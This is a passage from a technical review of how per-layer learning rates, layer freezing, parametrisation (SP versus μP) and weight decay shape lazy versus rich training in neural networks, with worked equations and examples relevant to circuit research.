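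SP and μP were close on the last two measures, but the formula's error was about three times larger in SP. Near the best learning rate, SP training was unstable, so the final loss varied erratically between settings. Raising only the embedding's learning rate in SP, from 1/n to a constant, removed the instability and made SP match μP on all three measures. Lowering only the embedding's learning rate in μP caused the same instability.

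The change to μP is equivalent to a slowing experiment that multiplies the embedding's learning rate by 1/n, or about 0.008 at width 128 and 0.0005 at width 2,048. As Kalra and Barkeshli remark, it is surprising that a slow layer destabilises training, when it might be expected only to delay it. SP trained smoothly at lower learning rates but ended at a higher loss. Slowing the embedding while keeping a learning rate tuned for the control run may therefore make a stable network unstable. A circuit may form late in such a run because the instability disrupted it, whether or not it needed anything the embedding was learning.

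The effect of changing layer normalisation's learning rate depended on the parametrisation. Raising it in SP made the formula's error about ten times larger, although this combination also had the lowest predicted loss at infinite width. Lowering it in μP did almost nothing. An experimenter would therefore have concluded that the learning rate of these gains is critical if they started from SP, but unimportant if they started from μP. Kalra and Barkeshli warn that the effect of one change can depend on how the other layers are scaled.

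Even a constant change can have an effect that varies with width, as with the attention divisor. The heads had 64 dimensions in every model, so the two divisors were always 8 and 64. When either parametrisation used the other's divisor, errors in the learning rate did more harm as the models widened, whereas in unmodified SP and μP they did less.

Changing the readout's initial size had little effect, except that μP with the larger readout was unstable at small widths. Kalra and Barkeshli attribute the small effect to the warm-up. A larger initial readout makes the loss more sharply curved at the start, but raising the learning rate gradually gives training time to reach flatter regions. In μP, training was unstable when the warm-up lasted only 1 to 5% of the run, so two slowing experiments that differ only in warm-up may not be comparable.

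This ranking of the layers is specific to the training method. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) studies deep linear networks trained by plain gradient descent on a squared loss. As the network widens, the best learning rate approaches a positive constant in μP but falls to zero in SP. The proof keeps the embedding and readout frozen, so this difference comes entirely from the readout's initial size, not from the embedding's learning rate. With AdamW, cross-entropy and a long warm-up, the readout's initial size hardly mattered.

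The same proof shows that freezing can have the same effect at all large widths. In a wide μP network with L trainable hidden matrices, each matrix contributes equally to the change in output after one step, and the best learning rate for that step is proportional to 1/L. Freezing one of four hidden matrices therefore removes a quarter of the first step's change in output, whether the network has 2,000 or 20,000 units per layer. Hayou's calculation gives these shares only for the first step, and later steps depend on how the weights have changed.

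### Changing the embedding's rate during training

Kalra and Barkeshli also trained a network in μP normally up to a chosen step, then cut the embedding's learning rate from a constant to 1/n for the rest of training. An early cut slowed learning drastically. The network later caught up much of the way, but its final loss remained about 0.1 to 0.2 higher than without the cut, and earlier cuts left larger gaps. For a language model, a gap of that size means the probability it assigns to the correct next token is about 10 to 18% lower on (geometric) average.

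The opposite experiment started with SP and raised the embedding's learning rate at a chosen step. Raising it early removed the instabilities and lowered the loss.

Kalra and Barkeshli conclude that the embedding's learning rate matters most early in training. The experiments are consistent with that, but cutting the rate earlier also means training for more steps at the low rate. A cut at step 1,000 leaves 9,000 slow steps, while a cut at step 8,000 leaves 2,000. Slowing the embedding for the same number of steps at different times, then restoring its rate, would separate the effect of timing from that of duration. The distinction matters for circuit experiments that freeze a component briefly at the start of training. The lasting gap in μP comes from a slowdown that never ended, so it doesn't show that a brief one would do permanent harm.

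### Freezing the embedding

Kalra and Barkeshli then froze the embedding at its random initial values for the whole run. In μP, training became markedly unstable, the best learning rate shifted, and the lowest loss rose considerably, though by less in wider models. Freezing did much less harm in SP, where it caused instability at small widths but barely changed the loss at large widths.

The size of the embedding complicates the comparison at small widths. With a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the embedding has 6.4 million weights at width 128, while the twelve blocks together have about 2.4 million. Freezing it therefore removes a large share of the trainable weights. Kalra and Barkeshli repeated the comparison using networks with equal numbers of trainable weights. In μP, the networks with frozen embeddings were still worse at every width, but by a smaller margin. In SP, they were better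 at small widths, and the unfrozen networks caught up at large widths.

Kalra and Barkeshli don't explain the difference between SP and μP. A plausible explanation is that freezing the embedding does little harm in SP at large width because the embedding was barely training anyway, whereas in μP freezing removes learning that ran at full speed at every width.

The inference doesn't explain why freezing the embedding also does less harm at larger widths in μP, where the embedding's speed doesn't change with width. Random embeddings may work better in wide networks because random vectors with more dimensions overlap less, which makes it easier for later layers to tell the tokens apart. SP also comes close to μP's best loss despite its slow embedding. If hidden layers can do that well with a nearly untrained embedding, it is puzzling that frozen μP networks do so much worse. The cause may be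 an interaction among the other three settings, which still differ between frozen μP and frozen SP networks, but testing that would require freezing the embedding in the intermediate combinations too.

Kalra and Barkeshli used a single random seed for each setting, one text dataset and a fixed depth, with models of up to about one billion parameters. A second seed could change a near-tie between frozen and unfrozen networks. The benefit of a faster embedding is better supported, since it appears across a range of learning rates and widths. They also found it in convolutional image classifiers trained with Adam, where raising the first layer's learning rate in SP brought the results close to μP's. But all these comparisons are of loss. Two language models can have the same loss even if their induction heads formed at different times, so even a convincing tie would not show that freezing the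 embedding leaves circuit formation unchanged.

### Weight decay changes with the learning rate

With AdamW, lowering a layer's learning rate also weakens its weight decay. As Kalra and Barkeshli write it, each step changes a weight θ by

Δθ = −η · φ(g) − η · λ · θ

where φ(g) is Adam's normalised gradient and λ the strength of weight decay. The learning rate multiplies both terms. A factor of 0.1 shortens the gradient step tenfold and also cuts the fraction of the weight that decays to a tenth.

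With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, weight decay removes one ten-thousandth of each weight per step. Without gradient updates, 37% of the initial weight would remain after 10,000 steps, compared with 90% in a layer slowed tenfold and all of it in a layer with a learning rate of zero. The slowed layer therefore keeps much more of its random initialisation than the layers around it. If a circuit forms late in such a run, an experimenter can't tell whether the delay came from smaller gradient steps or from slower decay of the initial weights.

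Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 keeps the product ηλ, and so the decay per step, unchanged, but it alters the balance between learning and decay. If the gradient pushes steadily in one direction, a weight stops growing when the two terms cancel at θ = −φ(g)/λ, so its final size is proportional to 1/λ. The slowed layer would therefore settle at a tenth of the control's weight size with ηλ fixed, whereas with λ fixed it would approach the same size as the control ten times more slowly. Keeping λ fixed is the more literal way to slow a layer, while keeping ηλ fixed is right for testing the gradient step separately from the decay of the initial weights. If a conclusion holds under both, weight decay is unlikely to be responsible for it.

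*Hyperparameter Transfer in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) treats AdamW's weights as a moving average of past updates. The average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 10,000 steps in the example and 100,000 in the slowed layer if its weight decay λ is unchanged. The study measures this span in passes through the training data and keeps it fixed across model sizes. With that rule and suitably scaled layers, one learning rate stayed near the best as models grew, whereas in SP the best rate fell.

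Kalra and Barkeshli scaled the weight decay λ in their 16 combinations so that ηλ did not depend on width, even when the embedding's learning rate did. A slowed embedding therefore lost its initial weights as fast as a normal one but took smaller steps to replace them. This could explain some of the harm, but not all of it, because SP was also unstable without weight decay. Stronger decay made SP's results more predictable, but never as predictable as μP's, and the strongest settings raised the predicted loss at infinite width by about 1.

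Freezing can raise the same issue, depending on how it is coded. If the experimenter sets the layer's learning rate to zero, both terms of the update are zero and the weights don't change. If the experimenter sets the gradient to zero but leaves the layer in the optimiser, the decay term remains and the weights still shrink throughout training. In the example, they would end at 37% of their initial size.

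### Width and laziness

The embedding's slowdown at large width might suggest that the whole network becomes lazy. It need not, because with cross-entropy and a shared SGD rate of 1/√n, the hidden layers of an SP network learn features at every width. The proof by Haas and colleagues also covers smaller rates. For a fully connected network with a shared rate proportional to n^(−α), and α between ½ and 1, the dependence on width is as follows:

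- the embedding's activations change by n^(−½ − α)
- the hidden layers' activations change by n^(½ − α)
- the raw outputs grow as n^(1 − α)

The hidden layers' change therefore vanishes as the network widens unless α = ½. Below ½, the activations and gradients grow without limit and training breaks down. With a squared loss, training breaks down for any α below 1, so wide SP networks cannot learn features at any α for which training is stable.

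The learning rates for lazy training and feature learning differ by a factor of √n, or about 45 at width 2,048. Width alone doesn't determine which regime a network is in. The loss function and the learning rate matter as much, so two wide networks with the same architecture and initial weights can be in different regimes.

Haas and colleagues tested the predictions on networks with widths n up to 16,384. In deep image classifiers, the largest usable learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n with cross-entropy and 1/n with a squared loss, and the best rate was usually close to it. The rate also scaled as 1/√n in transformers trained with SGD. With Adam, the best rate for transformers scaled roughly as 1/√n when the gains in their normalisation layers were trainable, but moved towards 1/n when those gains were fixed. Freezing this small set of parameters changed how the best rate for the whole network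 depended on width.

The table applies the scaling rules to the change from width 128 to width 2,048. It assumes full alignment, and it describes single steps.

| Optimiser and shared rate in SP | Embedding's change | Hidden layers' change |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 1/n | 64 times smaller | 4 times smaller |
| SGD, 1/√n | 16 times smaller | the same |
| Adam, 1/n | 16 times smaller | the same |
| Adam, 1/√n | 4 times smaller | 4 times larger |

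In each row the embedding falls behind the hidden layers by a factor of 16. Changing the shared learning rate affects how much both learn but can't restore the balance between them.

This imbalance can make networks generalise worse. Haas and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with 100 input dimensions, only two of which determined the label. Three-layer networks did worse on new data as they widened, because their first layer no longer learned to pick out the two relevant dimensions. Two-layer networks have no hidden-to-hidden matrix to destabilise, so they can use a learning rate that doesn't shrink with width. When trained with cross-entropy, they continued to generalise well as they widened. On this task, slowing the first layer would seriously harm a two-layer network but do much less harm to a wide three-layer one, whose first layer has already nearly stopped learning.

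The proof covers SGD on fully connected networks with a fixed number of training steps, and the experiments with Adam on transformers used one seed. The exponents can also be poor guides at practical widths. Haas and colleagues tuned the learning rate for three-layer networks trained with Adam at width 256. At that rate, the first layer's updates stayed large up to a width of about 8,000, and the predicted slowdown appeared only in wider networks.

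### From a small model to a large one

Suppose researchers studying circuits in a small model find that slowing the embedding tenfold delays the induction head in an SP transformer of width 128, trained with Adam at a shared rate proportional to 1/n. To reproduce the same balance between embedding and hidden layers at width 2,048, they would have to multiply the embedding's learning-rate factor by 16. The factor would rise from 0.1 to 1.6 for the slowed run and from 1 to 16 for the control run. Even the slowed run would then have a faster embedding than the ordinary large model. If they used 0.1 again and saw no delay, they would learn little about whether the small model's mechanism survives at scale, since the large control run already had a slower embedding than the small slowed run.

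A simpler solution is to keep the embedding's learning rate independent of width in both models. Kalra and Barkeshli found that this change alone gives SP most of μP's advantage with AdamW. It also makes the effect of multiplying the embedding's rate by 0.1 comparable across widths. The researchers would still need to match the warm-up and decide how to scale weight decay.

The effect also depends on the length of training. Kalra and Barkeshli's main experiments used 10,000 steps at every width, but large language models usually train on more data than small ones. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter and a fixed batch size, the number of steps grows roughly as the square of the width n, so a model 16 times as wide would take about 256 times as many steps. In SP with a learning rate that scales as 1/n, each embedding step would be 16 times smaller, but the total movement could be 16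 times larger if the steps pointed in the same direction. A layer that looks nearly frozen over 10,000 steps may therefore learn a lot in a full-length run. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the predicted loss at infinite width barely depended on the parametrisation, apart from two unstable combinations. One of those was μP with a slow embedding, so the layer's speed can still matter in longer training.

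Depth also limits how well a small model predicts the behaviour of a large one. In Haas and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, networks with two to four layers tolerated the same learning rate at all the widths tested, whereas those with six or more increasingly needed a rate that fell as 1/√n. They advise against using shallow or linear networks to predict how learning rates scale in deep ones. A two-layer attention model may therefore be a poor guide to what a given learning-rate factor will do in a model with dozens of layers, even if it is excellent for tracing an induction head. Widening the small model at its original depth, and separately deepening it at its original width, would show whether width or depth changes the result.

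## How unequal learning rates move a network between lazy and rich training

Chizat and colleagues made a network train lazily by giving it large initial weights. Lowering one layer's learning rate can have the same effect, because a layer with small updates behaves like one with large initial weights.

### From unequal rates to unequal sizes

Take a network with one hidden neuron and the output f(x) = a(w·x). The embedding weights w form a vector with one entry per input, and the readout weight a is a single number. Their learning rates are η_w and η_a. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, they follow

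da/dt = −η_a · ∂L/∂a and dw/dt = −η_w · ∂L/∂w

Now measure each weight in units of the square root of its learning rate, so that A = a/√η_a and V = w/√η_w. Because a = √η_a · A, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂A = √η_a · ∂L/∂a, and therefore

dA/dt = (da/dt)/√η_a = −√η_a · ∂L/∂a = −∂L/∂A

The same steps give dV/dt = −∂L/∂V. Both layers now have a learning rate of 1, and the output is

f(x) = √(η_a η_w) · A(V·x)

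The unequal rates have become unequal initial sizes, a₀/√η_a and w₀/√η_w, and a fixed multiplier on the output. For example, slowing the readout a hundredfold gives the same predictions throughout training as starting it ten times larger and multiplying the output by 0.1.

This reverses Karkada's single-layer calculation, and it works for every layer of any network, with a forward multiplier of √η in each. It also holds for SGD with finite steps, because dividing an update by √η_a works for a step of any length. It doesn't cover freezing a layer, because a learning rate of zero would mean dividing by zero.

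Changing one layer's learning rate therefore also changes, in effect, the layers' starting sizes. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) also links scale to how fast the layers learn. Its experiments control richness with a scale factor on the network's output, and it describes the richer settings as ones in which the intermediate layers learn faster than the readout.

Adam breaks this equivalence because it cancels a multiplier's effect on the gradient, as in the translation between parametrisations. So if epsilon is negligible, slowing the readout a hundredfold corresponds to starting it a hundred times larger, rather than ten times larger.

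Weight decay breaks the equivalence in another way. It adds −η_a λ a to da/dt, where λ is the strength of the decay, and the substitution then gives

dA/dt = −∂L/∂A − η_a λ A

The learning rate no longer appears in the gradient term, but it still appears in the decay term. Cutting the readout's learning rate a hundredfold is therefore equivalent to using a large readout with a hundredth of the decay, and changing the initial sizes alone can't reproduce that.

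### One hidden neuron, solved exactly

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved the one-neuron model for any pair of learning rates. The network computes β·x, where β = aw, so training has to move β to a target vector β*. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to β, then ∂L/∂a = w·g and ∂L/∂w = ag. Writing ‖w‖ for the length of w,

η_w · d(a²)/dt = −2 η_a η_w · a(w·g) = η_a · d(‖w‖²)/dt

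The two sides are always equal, so their difference never changes during training:

δ = η_w a² − η_a ‖w‖²

The sign of δ shows which layer changes faster relative to its own size. If δ is positive, the embedding changes faster, and Kunin and colleagues call the network upstream. If δ is negative, the readout changes faster, and they call the network downstream. If δ is zero, they call it balanced.

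The tangent kernel of the model has one term for each layer:

K(x, x′) = η_w a² (x·x′) + η_a (w·x)(w·x′)

The embedding's term treats all input directions alike. The readout's term responds only to the direction in which w points, because changing a can only lengthen or shorten β. Since δ is fixed, Kunin and colleagues can write the kernel without a and w. Let u be the direction of β, and let S = √(δ² + 4η_a η_w ‖β‖²). Then

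K(x, x′) = ½(S + δ)(x·x′) + ½(S − δ)(u·x)(u·x′)

When δ is large and positive, S is close to δ and the kernel is close to δ(x·x′), which doesn't change, so training is lazy. When δ is zero, the two terms have equal weight, and the kernel grows with β and turns with it, so training is rich. When δ is large and negative, only the u term is left. The readout first quickly brings β to the best length for its current direction, while the kernel hardly changes. The embedding then slowly turns β towards the target, and the kernel turns with it. Kunin and colleagues call this a delayed rich phase.

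A numerical example shows how much these cases differ. Suppose the two inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the network starts with a = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, and the target has length 1 but lies at 60° to the initial w. The initial β then has the right length but the wrong direction. Kernel distance is one minus the cosine similarity between the tangent kernels at two times, here the start and end of training.

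| | Equal rates of 1 | Readout slowed, η_a = 0.01 | Embedding slowed, η_w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Embedding's kernel term at the start | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Readout's kernel term at the start | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Kernel distance | 0.15 | 0.00004 | 0.74 |
| Time until the loss is 1% of its initial value | 2.5 | 2.3 | about 280 |

Reducing the readout's learning rate a hundredfold shortens the learning time only slightly. The time shortens because, with equal rates, the readout shrinks for a while as β turns, which slows the embedding. But the kernel distance falls by a factor of about 4,000, and the network changes from rich to lazy. An experimenter who compared only the loss curves would miss this change and conclude that the readout's learning rate is irrelevant.

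When the embedding is the slow layer, the result depends on when the experimenter measures it. At time 5, twice as long as the control run needs, nearly three quarters of the initial loss remains and the kernel distance is below 0.001, so the network looks lazy. By the end of training, it has the largest kernel distance of the three. If w starts almost perpendicular to the target, as random weights with many inputs usually do, the loss plateaus at the start of the slow phase and drops fairly suddenly at the end. In this model, slowing one layer can therefore produce a late, abrupt transition that the control run doesn't have.

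A factor of 0.1, which is more typical of slowing experiments, has a similar but weaker effect. Applying it to the readout reduces the kernel distance from 0.15 to 0.003, while applying it to the embedding raises the distance to 0.62.

The initial size of the weights also matters. If both layers start at 0.1 instead of 1, slowing the readout a hundredfold reduces the kernel distance only to 0.05. By the kernel's formula, training is lazy when δ is much larger than 2√(η_a η_w)‖β‖. The latter reaches 0.2 by the end of training in both cases. δ is 0.99 when the weights start at 1, but only 0.0099 when they start at 0.1, so the term in β soon exceeds it. The same learning-rate factor can therefore change the regime completely in one network and only partly in another.

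How rich training is depends on how far the weights have to move as well as on how the layers share the movement. The two-weight network that started at 10 and 10 was balanced but lazy, so balance alone doesn't make training rich.

An experimenter can also use the equivalence to slow the readout without changing the regime. With η_a = 0.01, the readout can start at 0.316 and the embedding at 3.16. Their initial product is still 1 and δ is 0, and β follows the same path as in the control run, but at a tenth of the speed.

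When the training data allow many solutions, δ also affects which one the network finds. Kunin and colleagues show that, from very small initial weights, upstream and balanced networks favour the same solution, while strongly downstream networks tend to keep the initial direction of β. A network with a slowed embedding may therefore fit the training data as well as the control run but give different answers on new inputs.

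### Imbalance during ordinary training

Kunin and colleagues point out that the finite steps and random batches of SGD break the conservation of δ. In the version of the model with a single input equal to 1, where w is just a number, one step of gradient descent multiplies δ by

1 − η_a η_w r²

where r is the current error. For steps of moderate size this factor lies between 0 and 1, so large steps and large errors move the network towards balance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Ghosh and colleagues (2025) that sufficiently large learning rates can balance deep linear networks. Its own test on a fully connected image classifier gave a mixed result. The layers were most balanced at a learning rate of 0.01 and less so at both higher and lower rates.

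Weight decay also changes δ, and here the cause of the imbalance matters. In the one-neuron model it contributes

dδ/dt = −2 λ η_a η_w (a² − ‖w‖²)

If the learning rates are equal but the initial sizes differ, this weight-decay term steadily shrinks δ to zero. If the learning rates differ, the term vanishes when the two layers have the same size, where δ = (η_w − η_a)a², which isn't zero. In the example with the slowed readout, δ would stay near 0.99. Most experiments on imbalance change initial sizes. Weight decay gradually removes that imbalance but not one created by learning rates, so in long runs with weight decay these experiments may understate the effect of a learning-rate factor.

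### Wider linear networks

Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved two-layer linear networks with many hidden units and outputs. They use one learning rate and vary the initial sizes, but for gradient flow the substitution carries their results over to unequal rates. With W₁ for the embedding matrix and W₂ for the readout matrix, they assume that

W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = δI

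where I is the identity matrix. The condition gives every hidden unit the same imbalance, and if it holds at the start it holds throughout training. Dominé and colleagues show that the usual random initialisation comes close to satisfying it in wide networks.

A linear task splits into independent components, some stronger than others. If the initial weights point along these components, each component has its own learning curve. Near δ = 0 the curve is S-shaped, and the network learns the strong components first. When |δ| is large, every component approaches its target as 1 − e^(−|δ|t), at the same speed whatever its strength. If a circuit needs one component before it can use another, slowing a layer may therefore change the order of learning as well as its pace.

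Which layer an experimenter has to slow to make training lazy depends on the network's shape. Dominé and colleagues compare networks with as many hidden units as the smaller of their input and output:

| Shape | Embedding learns faster | Readout learns faster |
|---|---|---|
| More inputs than outputs | lazy | lazy, then rich |
| As many inputs as outputs | lazy | lazy |
| More outputs than inputs | lazy, then rich | lazy |

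At first, the faster layer does nearly all the learning, so the outcome depends on whether it can reach the solution alone. With 100 inputs, 10 hidden units and 10 outputs, an almost fixed readout can still produce any 10 output values, so the embedding can learn the whole task. But an almost fixed embedding discards 90 of the 100 input directions. Training the readout can't recover them, so the network can't reach the solution until the slow embedding changes. The one-neuron model also has more inputs than outputs, which is why only slowing the embedding led to a delayed rich phase.

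These results don't cover networks with fewer hidden units than both inputs and outputs. Language models are in that group because their vocabulary is usually much larger than their width, so the table doesn't predict which of their layers would produce a delay.

Dominé and colleagues also tested which layers learn the task's structure by training networks on a small dataset of living things arranged in a hierarchy, with δ set to −2, 0 and 2. At δ = 0, the hierarchy appeared in both layers. At −2 and 2, it appeared only in the layer with smaller initial weights, while the other layer stayed close to a task-independent projection. Since slowing a layer is equivalent to giving it larger initial weights, the structure should then appear in the layers whose learning rates the experimenter left unchanged.

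The small layer contributes so little to the kernel that the kernel barely changes, even though the layer's weights become structured. Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime. In circuit research, then, finding structured weights in one layer doesn't prove that training was rich.

### Why ReLU networks behave differently

A ReLU network replaces each negative hidden value with zero. Its output, with one hidden layer, is

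f(x) = Σₖ aₖ · max(0, wₖ·x)

Kunin and colleagues call the pattern of which neurons are on and off for a given input the activation pattern. Each neuron has its own conserved quantity δₖ and its own kernel like that of the one-neuron model, but the neuron contributes to K(x, x′) only if it is on for both inputs. K(x, x′) can therefore change as neurons switch on or off, even when the individual neurons' kernels stay constant.

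The direction of wₖ alone determines when neuron k is on, while the readout weight aₖ only scales the neuron's contribution. If the readout learns much faster than the embedding, the directions stay almost fixed, and so do the activation patterns and the kernel. The network then trains lazily, fitting the data by reweighting random features. If it has too few neurons to fit the data this way, the embedding directions eventually have to change, and a delayed rich phase follows.

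If the embedding learns faster, the directions change and the patterns change with them. A linear network would be lazy in this case, but a ReLU network can learn features quickly. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the same exception in *Position*, which argues for studying linear models first. They note that training only the last layer of a two-layer ReLU network is a linear problem, while training only the first layer can produce feature learning.

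How much a neuron turns can be read off its kernel. Kunin and colleagues' equations separate changes in the direction of βₖ = aₖwₖ from changes in its length. For a given gradient, the amount of turning relative to growth is proportional to the embedding's share of the neuron's kernel:

η_w aₖ² / (η_w aₖ² + η_a ‖wₖ‖²)

If aₖ and wₖ both have size 1, this share is one half with equal learning rates. Slowing the readout a hundredfold raises it to 99%, and slowing the embedding by the same factor lowers it to 1%. From a balanced start, slowing the readout can therefore at most double the turning for a given amount of growth, while slowing the embedding can remove nearly all the turning.

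However, control runs often don't start balanced. In a two-layer SP network of width n, ‖wₖ‖² is about 1 and aₖ² is about 1/n. With one shared learning rate η, δₖ is therefore about η(1/n − 1), or −0.999η at n = 1,024, which is strongly downstream. The embedding's share of the kernel is about 0.1%, so the embedding is nearly frozen, as described earlier. Cutting the embedding's learning rate tenfold hardly changes δₖ. Cutting the readout's learning rate tenfold brings δₖ to about −0.1η and raises the embedding's share to about 1%, so the network moves towards balance. The same cut to the readout's learning rate would push a balanced linear network into lazy training. An experimenter who knows only which layer was slowed therefore can't tell whether training became lazier or richer.

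### Experiments on ReLU networks, images and grokking

Kunin and colleagues tested these ideas by changing the size of the initial weights. In most experiments they divided the first layer's weights by a number α and multiplied the last layer's by α, which leaves the network's initial output unchanged. Under gradient descent without weight decay, this is equivalent to multiplying the first layer's learning rate by α² and dividing the last layer's by α². At α = 10, the first layer's rate is effectively 10,000 times the last layer's, a much larger imbalance than in most slowing experiments. At α = 1.8, the ratio is about 10.

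Kunin and colleagues began with Chizat and colleagues' task, in which a wide ReLU network learns from data generated by a network with three neurons. In the smaller version, the wide network had two inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 20 training examples, and trained for a million steps. With balanced layers, the initial size of the weights had the effect Chizat and colleagues had found. Kunin and colleagues then kept the overall scale small and set δ to 1 or −1. The neurons lined up closely with the three they had to recover at δ = 1, but not at all at δ = −1.

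The larger version had 100 inputs and 1,000 training examples. Kunin and colleagues varied δ from −1 to 1 and an overall scale τ from 0.1 to 2, with 16 random seeds for each combination. They measured the kernel distance and the error on 10,000 new examples. Small, strongly upstream networks had the lowest error. In the caption, Kunin and colleagues describe learning in this region as lazy. This must be a slip for "rich", because they describe rapid feature learning in the same region in the neighbouring experiment and the rest of the paper.

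They also counted how many neurons switched between on and off. Many did in the small upstream networks, although the weights moved only a short distance. At τ = 0.1 and δ = 1, each embedding vector starts with a length of 0.01, so turning it through 90° moves it by only 0.014. A balanced network with the same τ starts with vectors ten times as long and has to move them ten times as far for the same turn. The distance weights move is therefore a poor measure of feature learning when the layers are unbalanced.

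Kunin and colleagues found support for this explanation when they trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, to classify handwritten digits. Averaged over eight runs, the kernel changed substantially early in training, even with the standard initialisation. The change followed the activation patterns more closely than it followed the distance the weights moved. Changing α affected how much the kernel moved.

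To see what early layers learn, they trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 15×15 filters in place of the usual 3×3 and no weight decay. They divided the initial filter weights by α. Networks that started with smaller filters learned much smoother ones, closer to the edge detectors that image networks often develop. (According to the caption, the small filters had α below 1, but dividing by such an α would make them larger.) Training and test accuracy were similar at every α, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that the early layers had learned different features.

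Their third test used an artificial hierarchical classification task. Each of eight classes expands through three levels of rules into a string of eight symbols, and several strings can mean the same thing. A network with three hidden layers of 64 units learned the classes from examples. Over six values of α from 0.03 to 10, with six random seeds each, upstream networks needed fewer training examples and downstream networks needed more. The test used SGD with momentum and no weight decay, so the translation into learning rates applies exactly.

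The last experiment is the closest to circuit research. Kunin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, where researchers often explain grokking as a switch from lazy to rich training. They divided the token and position embeddings by values of α from 0.1 to 10 and multiplied the model's output by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. For each of the 25 combinations, they ran five seeds for up to 30,000 steps and recorded when validation accuracy reached 99%. Shrinking the embeddings, which hold less than 6% of the parameters, made the networks grok considerably sooner, and the fastest networks were unbalanced and rich.

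The grokking result suggests that how fast an embedding learns relative to the rest of a transformer can determine when generalisation appears. It is weaker evidence about learning rates than the hierarchy experiment because a smaller embedding also contributes less to the sum of signals that later parts of the transformer read, and no later layer was enlarged to compensate. Slowing learning in the rest of the network would make the embedding learn relatively faster without this side effect.

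### Tests with Adam and with unequal rates

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) extended the work to networks that are trained on one task and then fine-tuned on another. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 image dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Before training, they rescaled the first layer and the first three of the network's four stages. Networks whose early layers started smaller than usual did better on new images after fine-tuning. The ranking of individual scales was not always consistent, but Anguita and colleagues found those differences statistically insignificant.

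The advantage shrank slightly but persisted when they replaced SGD with Adam and added weight decay. Neither the exact equivalence nor the conservation of δ holds in that setting, so the theory's qualitative prediction seems to apply more widely than its equations. They also trained a small transformer with Adam, without weight decay, on six modular arithmetic problems at once, then fine-tuned it on nine moduli, three of them already used in training. Over 25 seeds, smaller initial embeddings generally gave lower validation error.

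In the image network, Anguita and colleagues measured how many dimensions the internal features occupied and how many of those dimensions remained after fine-tuning. They didn't measure kernel distance. In the last stage, the features became more compact and mostly reused existing dimensions, which fits their prediction of feature learning that builds on earlier features. This result doesn't show whether the same change of scale made the original training richer.

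In *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, Pang, Kothapalli and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rates of the two layers, η₁ and η₂, while keeping their sum fixed. They calculated the test loss of two-layer linear networks with random orthogonal initial weights after one and two steps of gradient descent. Equal rates don't give the lowest loss after one step. After two steps, they are locally optimal in wide networks with a suitable total rate, meaning that small departures from equality increase the loss.

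Multiplying out their update equations explains the difference. After one step, the useful part of the change in the network's function is proportional to η₁ + η₂, so it doesn't depend on how a fixed sum is divided between the layers. The change also includes an unwanted random matrix proportional to η₁η₂, which for a fixed sum is largest when the rates are equal. In the second step, each layer's gradient also reflects what the other layer learned in the first. This adds a useful contribution proportional to η₁η₂, which grows when both layers learn.

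Pang and colleagues found similar behaviour in three-layer networks with a fixed readout, and their simulations with 1,000 hidden units closely matched the formulas. Their results concern test loss rather than lazy and rich training, and cover only the first two steps. Even so, the best division of learning rates changed between the first step and the second. A brief slowdown at the start of training may therefore have a different effect from the same slowdown later.

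## What freezing a layer does to the tangent kernel

The substitution that turns a slow layer into a large one divides by the layer's learning rate, so it fails for a frozen layer, whose rate is zero. The tangent kernel covers both cases. It is a sum of one term per layer, and slowing layer l shrinks its term K_l, while freezing the layer removes the term. In lazy training the terms themselves hardly change, so the intervention acts only by reweighting them. The terms usually differ in shape, so this reweighting does more than slow the network's learning.

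### Two patterns and two layers

The kernel determines which patterns in the data the network learns quickly. Each pattern is an eigenfunction of the kernel, a function of the input whose strength is its eigenvalue. With a squared loss and a constant kernel, the error in a pattern of strength s shrinks as e^(−st), where t is time.

Suppose layer 1 contributes a strength of 1 to the first pattern and 0.1 to the second, and layer 2 contributes 0.1 to the first and 1 to the second. The table shows how long the network takes to remove 90% of its error in each pattern.

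| | Strength, pattern 1 | Strength, pattern 2 | Time, pattern 1 | Time, pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers at full rate | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Both layers at half rate | 0.55 | 0.55 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Layer 2 slowed tenfold | 1.01 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Layer 2 frozen | 1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 23 |

In the control run, the network learns both patterns together. With layer 2 frozen, it learns the first almost as fast as before and the second ten times more slowly than the first. Neither network learns any features, and neither pattern depends on the other, although an experimenter might conclude that the second pattern builds on the first or requires a feature that layer 2 has to develop. Freezing layer 1 instead would reverse the order in which the network learns the patterns.

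### Which patterns each layer supplies

Dandi and Jacot (2021), in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis*, found this kind of division in wide networks whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. They sort patterns by degree, where low-degree patterns vary smoothly with the input and high-degree patterns fluctuate rapidly. In a two-layer network, the embedding's share of the strength rises with the degree.

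Let σ be the activation function and ρ the cosine of the angle between two inputs, x and x′, of length 1. The readout's term is the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′) over random weight vectors w, and it depends only on ρ. The gradient reaches the embedding through the activation function, so the embedding's term contains the derivative of σ in place of σ. This term equals ρ times the derivative of the readout's term with respect to ρ, so if the readout's term contains bᵢρⁱ, the embedding's term contains i·bᵢρⁱ.

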